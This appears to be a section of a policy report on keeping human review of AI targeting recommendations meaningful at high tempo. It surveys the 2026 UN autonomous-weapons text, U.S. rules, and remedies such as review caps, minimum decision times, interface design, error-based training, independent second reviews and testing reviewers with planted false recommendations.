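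Some members of Congress have started to examine these systems. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decision support systems as well as autonomous targeting tools, and lists the erosion of human control among its concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts and a governance institute, and none represented the Pentagon. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned that a person's approval may not amount to control. The commission holds hearings on human rights but cannot send bills to the House, so the hearing could put the issue on record without changing any rule. A week later, Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers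 had written to defence officials because they feared that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that faulty operations may have resulted.

### The UN text on autonomous weapons

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, their expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement, according to a UN (2026) transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates.

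The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not appear to cover software that only recommends targets. Its December 2025 draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A person who must approve each strike is intervening, so an army could keep a system outside the rules just by having someone click "accept".

The August 2026 draft contained more detail on human control than the adopted text seems to. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft's existing elements, singling out a paragraph with practical measures for human judgement and control and another requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version affirms that compliance with the law requires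 human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text, and the references to those four qualities were removed. Losing traceability may harm checking the most, because a reviewer needs to know where a claim came from before comparing it with another source.

States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control. If other states read the text this way, it mostly restates duties they already have.

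In November 2026 the treaty's parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so one objection can block a treaty.

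The rules and recommendations compare as follows:

| | Legal force | Covers software that only recommends targets? | Requirement that bears on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binding on parties, with similar duties for others under custom | Yes, if someone uses it to plan or decide on an attack | Everything feasible to verify a target |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | No | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
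| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Training to reduce automation bias |
| UN text of September 2026 | Not binding | Apparently not | Human control and judgement |
| ICRC recommendations on decision support | Advice | Yes | Sufficient time and space for deliberation |

Article 57, the 2023 directive, the declaration and the ICRC's recommendations set neither a minimum review time nor a maximum number of targets per reviewer. Human Rights Watch mentions no such limit in its account of the UN text.

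### More lawful targets, less restraint

All these rules concern whether a particular strike is lawful. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, an Israeli professor of international law, argue that faster targeting could greatly increase destruction even if every check succeeded. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy forces but do not require them. Armies have often left lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and attack them all. Shereshevsky and Shany call this gap between what the law allows and what armies do the *principle of restraint* and expect software to narrow it.

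Shereshevsky compares a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose the army attacks them all, each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and one death is not excessive for any of the targets. The expected number of civilian deaths rises from 100 to 18,250 a year, though every strike is lawful. The rule against excessive harm applies to each attack separately, so it does not limit the total.

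Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical and raises the main objection himself, which is that armies in a bitter urban war might cause as much destruction without the software. Bombers destroyed whole cities in the Second World War with no AI to find targets. But Protocol I now prohibits treating a whole city as a single target. An army that obeys this rule needs separate, verified targets, so a shortage of them may limit its attacks.

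A longer list of targets could also reduce harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least, and software that finds ten alternatives makes a safer choice more likely. But an army with enough ammunition may attack all ten, which would remove this benefit.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter limits for strikes that rely on decision support. The law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or permit it only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high-value, and defenders might place more of their forces among civilians to exploit the limit. Hurried officers may also treat any strike below the fixed number as lawful, a danger Dorsey sees in casualty cutoffs. To avoid this, officers would still have to judge each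 strike below the limit individually, which takes as long as it would without the limit.

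## Ways to protect checking at high tempo

No treaty or American policy specifies how long a check must take, so armed forces and legislators have to protect checking in other ways. They can limit what reaches reviewers, guarantee a minimum time, settle questions in advance, redesign the screen, train people on the machine's mistakes, or add a second reviewer. Researchers have tried some of these measures on students and online volunteers, but the military evidence consists mostly of accidents and officers' proposals.

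### Limiting and sorting recommendations

The most direct remedy for volume pressure is to send reviewers no more recommendations than they can check. By the occupancy formula, 20 reviewers who spend 70 per cent of their time checking have a combined 840 minutes for it each hour. That is enough for 84 ten-minute checks, so a commander could cap the software's output at 84 recommendations an hour.

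Reviewers could divide the same 840 minutes by stakes, giving more time to the recommendations where a mistake would do more harm. Suppose 60 of the 84 recommendations concern vehicles in open country with live video, and 24 concern buildings or vehicles near houses. Reviewers could spend four minutes on each of the 60 and 25 minutes on each of the 24. Talbert likewise wants to slow down only decisions with irreversible consequences and let other parts of the targeting cycle run at machine speed.

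The evidence for a cap is indirect. Simulated missile controllers performed worse when they were very busy, but nobody appears to have tested a cap on a targeting staff. A force may also be able to add reviewers instead of dropping targets. Summers calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but this assumes that one person makes them all in turn. Twenty people sharing the work around the clock would have almost half an hour for each.

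A cap also has a military drawback. If 120 recommendations arrive in an hour, 36 have to wait, and some of those targets will leave. If software selects which ones wait, it may hold back the most dangerous launcher without the commander knowing.

Sorting fails when the error that needs catching also affects the sorting. Software that mistakes a farmhouse for an empty barn will rate the strike as low-stakes and send it for a four-minute check. The database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so sorting by type of target might have put it among the routine cases. Sorting by the age of the newest image that staff had used would have flagged it. Sorting by facts that are hard to get wrong is safer, as is giving a random sample of the "easy" cases the full check.

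### The five-second minimum

In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* mentions systems that protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds.

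ARI takes the number mainly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. It states that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. In one of its sources, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated videos of motorway traffic lasting one to 20 seconds. After each video, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

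Participants' car counts stopped improving significantly after seven seconds, and their placement of the cars after 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. None of the videos lasted five seconds. In a pilot test, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. They generally considered 12 seconds sufficient, and the minimum was three seconds.

The experiment also tested only part of a reviewer's job. Lu and colleagues point out that it mainly measured perception, because participants did not have to work out which cars mattered or decide what to do. It cannot show that anyone can understand a recommendation in five seconds or find a reason to reject it in that time. A follow-up study of drivers, *Take over!*, cites research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness of the traffic.

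ARI also cites research that found people were worse at telling friend from foe when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. This is a reason to avoid old data, but it does not show that people do worse when they have ten seconds to think while live data keep arriving.

Five seconds may be enough for an air defence operator to use a veto. If she has been watching an aircraft for a minute and has just heard that a friendly jet is returning on the same route, she only needs to connect the two facts and press a button. But the exemption could remove this protection when she most needs it. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had classified it as an incoming missile, and intercepting incoming missiles is the kind of action ARI would exempt. ARI says less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, and concedes that a five-second rule might not have saved the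 aircraft.

Five seconds is far too short for a planned strike. A reviewer could read the label and the confidence score, but could not watch the video or find out who lives in the building. The disputed 20-second reviews in Gaza would have passed, at four times the minimum. The rule would take only 83 minutes of reviewers' time per 1,000 decisions, but it would achieve very little.

A minimum review time can also become the normal time. Operators may wait for the countdown to end and press "approve", and the force can still report that it complied. ARI accepts that time is "necessary but insufficient" and that people also need training, suitable displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The more useful part of its proposal may be the requirement that commanders justify removing people from the decision.

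### Deciding earlier

When staff agree on limits before an operation, the person on duty has fewer questions to settle during it. Air defence crews already do this when they restrict automatic fire to objects moving at a certain speed or in a certain area. For planned strikes, a headquarters could forbid attacks on any fixed site whose newest image is more than 90 days old.

Summers gives an example of a decision that would be easier to consider in advance. Intelligence staff locate an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but he is in contact with a group that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. He prepares to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. Officers who have not yet considered the talks have minutes to weigh them. If they had decided a week earlier that the talks mattered more, they could let him go. Summers wants allied governments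 to agree now on which judgements must stay with people, but doubts that any fixed rule could settle a case like this. New information, such as a warning that the commander was about to order an attack, could change the answer.

Governments can also decide in advance where a model is fit for use. ARI wants suppliers to provide a document for each system that lists its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. It cites the example of Maven's image-recognition software, which was trained mainly on data from the American war in Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use for tracking refugees there until developers added satellite images of the country. A commander who knew of this limitation beforehand could tell reviewers not to trust the software's labels in Ukraine.

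This remedy takes days of staff time before an operation but almost none during it. The evidence for it comes from a few systems rather than trials. According to Kahn and colleagues' study of automation bias, Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic rules for querying aircraft, labelling them and clearing false tracks from the screen. They can therefore automate a fairly harmless task and still label aircraft themselves.

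A bad rule, however, affects every case it covers. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that told Aegis crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it had not given the correct identification response and time was short. The manual was not written in a hurry, yet it made a shortage of time a reason to treat an aircraft as hostile.

### Screens that ask for a judgement first

Talbert suggests hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. The analyst would still see the label, and so would start from the machine's answer. A stricter design would hide the label too. The analyst would watch the unmarked video and say what the truck is before seeing the software's label, "rocket launcher". If the two answers differed, the case would get a longer check.

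Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredients for healthier meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, others had to request it, and others had to wait for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. Tired reviewers might look for ways around such a screen. Participants in the face-matching experiment also gave up some right answers even though they had answered first.

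Explanations can weaken human checking. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if people can use it to verify the answer. A targeting screen should therefore show the decisive video frame and the source and date of each report, not just a paragraph of reasons.

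Talbert also wants the software to display competing labels and other possible targets, and to make rejecting a recommendation as easy as accepting it. If it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, he writes, people will approve by default. But if the screen shows too many doubts, reviewers can miss the important one. Kahn and colleagues describe an Air France airliner whose autopilot shut off over the Atlantic in 2009. The flurry of warnings that followed made it extremely hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and it crashed. Reviewers would also soon learn to ignore warnings if the software attached one to every target.

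Talbert's last suggestion is that the person who authorises a strike should first write one sentence on why the target qualifies at that moment. If the sentence takes 15 seconds, 84 decisions an hour would use 21 of the 840 minutes available, and 1,000 decisions an hour would use 250 minutes, or 30 per cent. Talbert warns that such steps can turn into ritual. A hurried officer could paste the same sentence every time, or have a language model write it.

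### Training with machine errors

Letting people see a machine fail does more to make them check its advice than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant and received automated diagnoses of its faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence behind the machine's advice than those who had only been told it could be wrong. They still did not check everything they should have, and the sample is too small for a firm estimate of the benefit.

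Training may also reduce one kind of error but not another. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias in a flight simulation reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, but not omission errors, in which they miss something the computer failed to report. A targeting course would therefore need scenes in which the software has missed a launcher, as well as scenes with false labels.

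Training does not lengthen individual checks, but it takes analysts away from their work for days, and they have to repeat it when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues use the Boeing 737 Max to show what can happen when users are not properly trained on new software. Boeing added software to help keep the aircraft stable but did not explain it properly to pilots. When the software acted wrongly on three flights, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Maven's users have already been through one software change, when the Pentagon replaced Claude.

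Stress can defeat training, as it did on the Vincennes, and training can also make people too suspicious of the machine. A force should not assume that its personnel start out trusting the machine too much, since the Israeli participants trusted it less than they trusted a human officer. In the Australian experiments, AI labels made no detectable difference to when 81 cadets chose to shoot (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). People who already ignore the machine may need practice with cases where it is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

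### An independent second review

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Talbert proposes that the person who uses AI to find a target should not also authorise the attack, a separation that is already normal in American practice. To be independent, the second reviewer has to start from the video and the original reports, preferably without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

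Adding a second person at the same screen may not catch more errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss events the computer did not report. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy has several qualified sailors identify a radar track on an Aegis ship. On the Vincennes, though, these sailors all heard the same voice circuit and repeated one man's report of an F-14.

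Software can lack independence in the same way. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models lose the variety of views that would let some of them notice what the models miss. This is a problem for Summers' proposal to use AI as a "live red team" that attacks each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. A second model might find a contradiction that a tired officer would overlook, but if both models use the same outdated database, which lists a school as a military base, the second will confirm the error. The second model therefore needs different sources and preferably a different developer.

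A second human review doubles the checking time for every target that gets one. Giving the 24 most serious recommendations in the earlier example a second 25-minute review each would require about 15 more reviewers. These jobs are easy to cut from a budget because nobody sees the strikes the reviewers prevent. Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that staff who worked on reducing civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs. Funding for their data platform had also ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

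### Measuring whether the checks work

A commander can test a review process by putting false recommendations into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The reviewers must not know which cases are tests, and the tests should cover different kinds of error, such as a wrong label, an old image or a family missing from the report.

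Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 false recommendations in a test, or 80 per cent. With only 50 cases, chance could easily have shifted the result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. A range calculated this way captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. If the software makes 40 errors in 1,000 recommendations, reviewers would miss eight at the measured rate, about four at the top of the interval and about 13 at the bottom.

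To find out what haste does, the commander has to repeat the test at different tempos with equally difficult errors. The results might look like this:

| Average time per check | False recommendations caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 of 50 (80%) | 67–89% |
| 2 minutes | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58–83% |
| 30 seconds | 25 of 50 (50%) | 37–63% |

In this invented example, cutting the time from ten minutes to two may have made no difference, because luck alone could explain the gap of eight percentage points. Cutting it to 30 seconds almost certainly made checking worse. The commander would need about 250 tests at each tempo to measure a rate of 80 per cent to within five points. These intervals assume that the tests are independent. If five reviewers each took ten tests and one was careless, the uncertainty would be greater.

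The commander must also count how many sound recommendations the reviewers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

An approval rate cannot replace this test, because it doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the right recommendations. Suppose two teams each review 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and both approve 90. If one team rejected exactly the ten wrong ones and the other rejected ten at random, their approval rates would be the same, but the second team would probably have approved about nine wrong ones. Likewise, a 99 per cent approval rate may mean that nobody is checking or that the software is very good. Review times also prove little, since a skilled reviewer may check a recommendation properly in ten seconds, while an inattentive one may take much longer.

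Testing reviewers with inserted errors takes up their time, about eight hours for 50 ten-minute tests. It may also make them seem better at catching errors than they normally are, because people find common things more easily than rare ones. In Wolfe and colleagues' *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), volunteers looking for tools in images of luggage missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. If one real recommendation in 200 is wrong and one case in ten is a test, reviewers will probably do better than they would without the tests.

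That is an advantage in everyday work. If each check takes ten minutes, adding one test for every 50 recommendations would keep a reviewer in practice by giving her something to find about every seven hours instead of every 33.

The tests must also be safe. In 2003 a false track and a misunderstood order led a Patriot battery to kill a Navy pilot. The software must stop an approved test target before it reaches anyone who could fire at it. If commanders punish people for missed tests, reviewers will try to spot tests instead of errors.

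### When delay costs lives

Every extra minute gives an enemy time to fire, move or strike first. Talbert, who wants more safeguards, concedes that "slow can be dead" in a war between major powers. ARI admits that even a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that human review can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage.

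The Cipher Brief limits this argument to certain decisions, and begins with cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker that found the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and its exploitation by attackers fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who spends a day on approvals will often be too late. A mistaken countermeasure also usually puts fewer lives at direct risk than a mistaken air strike.

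The cost of delay therefore has to be weighed separately for each type of decision:

| Decision | What ten more minutes could cost | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | The ship or battery it is aimed at | Limits set beforehand, and a veto if there is time |
| Striking a launcher that may drive away | The chance to hit it, and perhaps further attacks | Agreed rules and a short check of the video |
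| Striking a fixed building | Usually little | A recent image and an independent second review |
| Boarding a foreign ship | Usually little | A return to the original intelligence |

Suppose software proposes 100 strikes on launchers and is wrong in 15 cases. A ten-minute check prevents 12 of the 15 wrong strikes, but 17 of the 85 real launchers drive away in the meantime. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on who is near the wrong targets and what the escaped launchers would do next, and reasonable commanders could disagree. If the targets were buildings, the same check would prevent 12 wrong strikes and take only the reviewers' time.

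Commanders who want speed have a reason to call every target urgent. A force can test whether targets were really urgent by looking again at those its staff rushed through but did not strike. If most are still in the same place a day later, there was time to check them.
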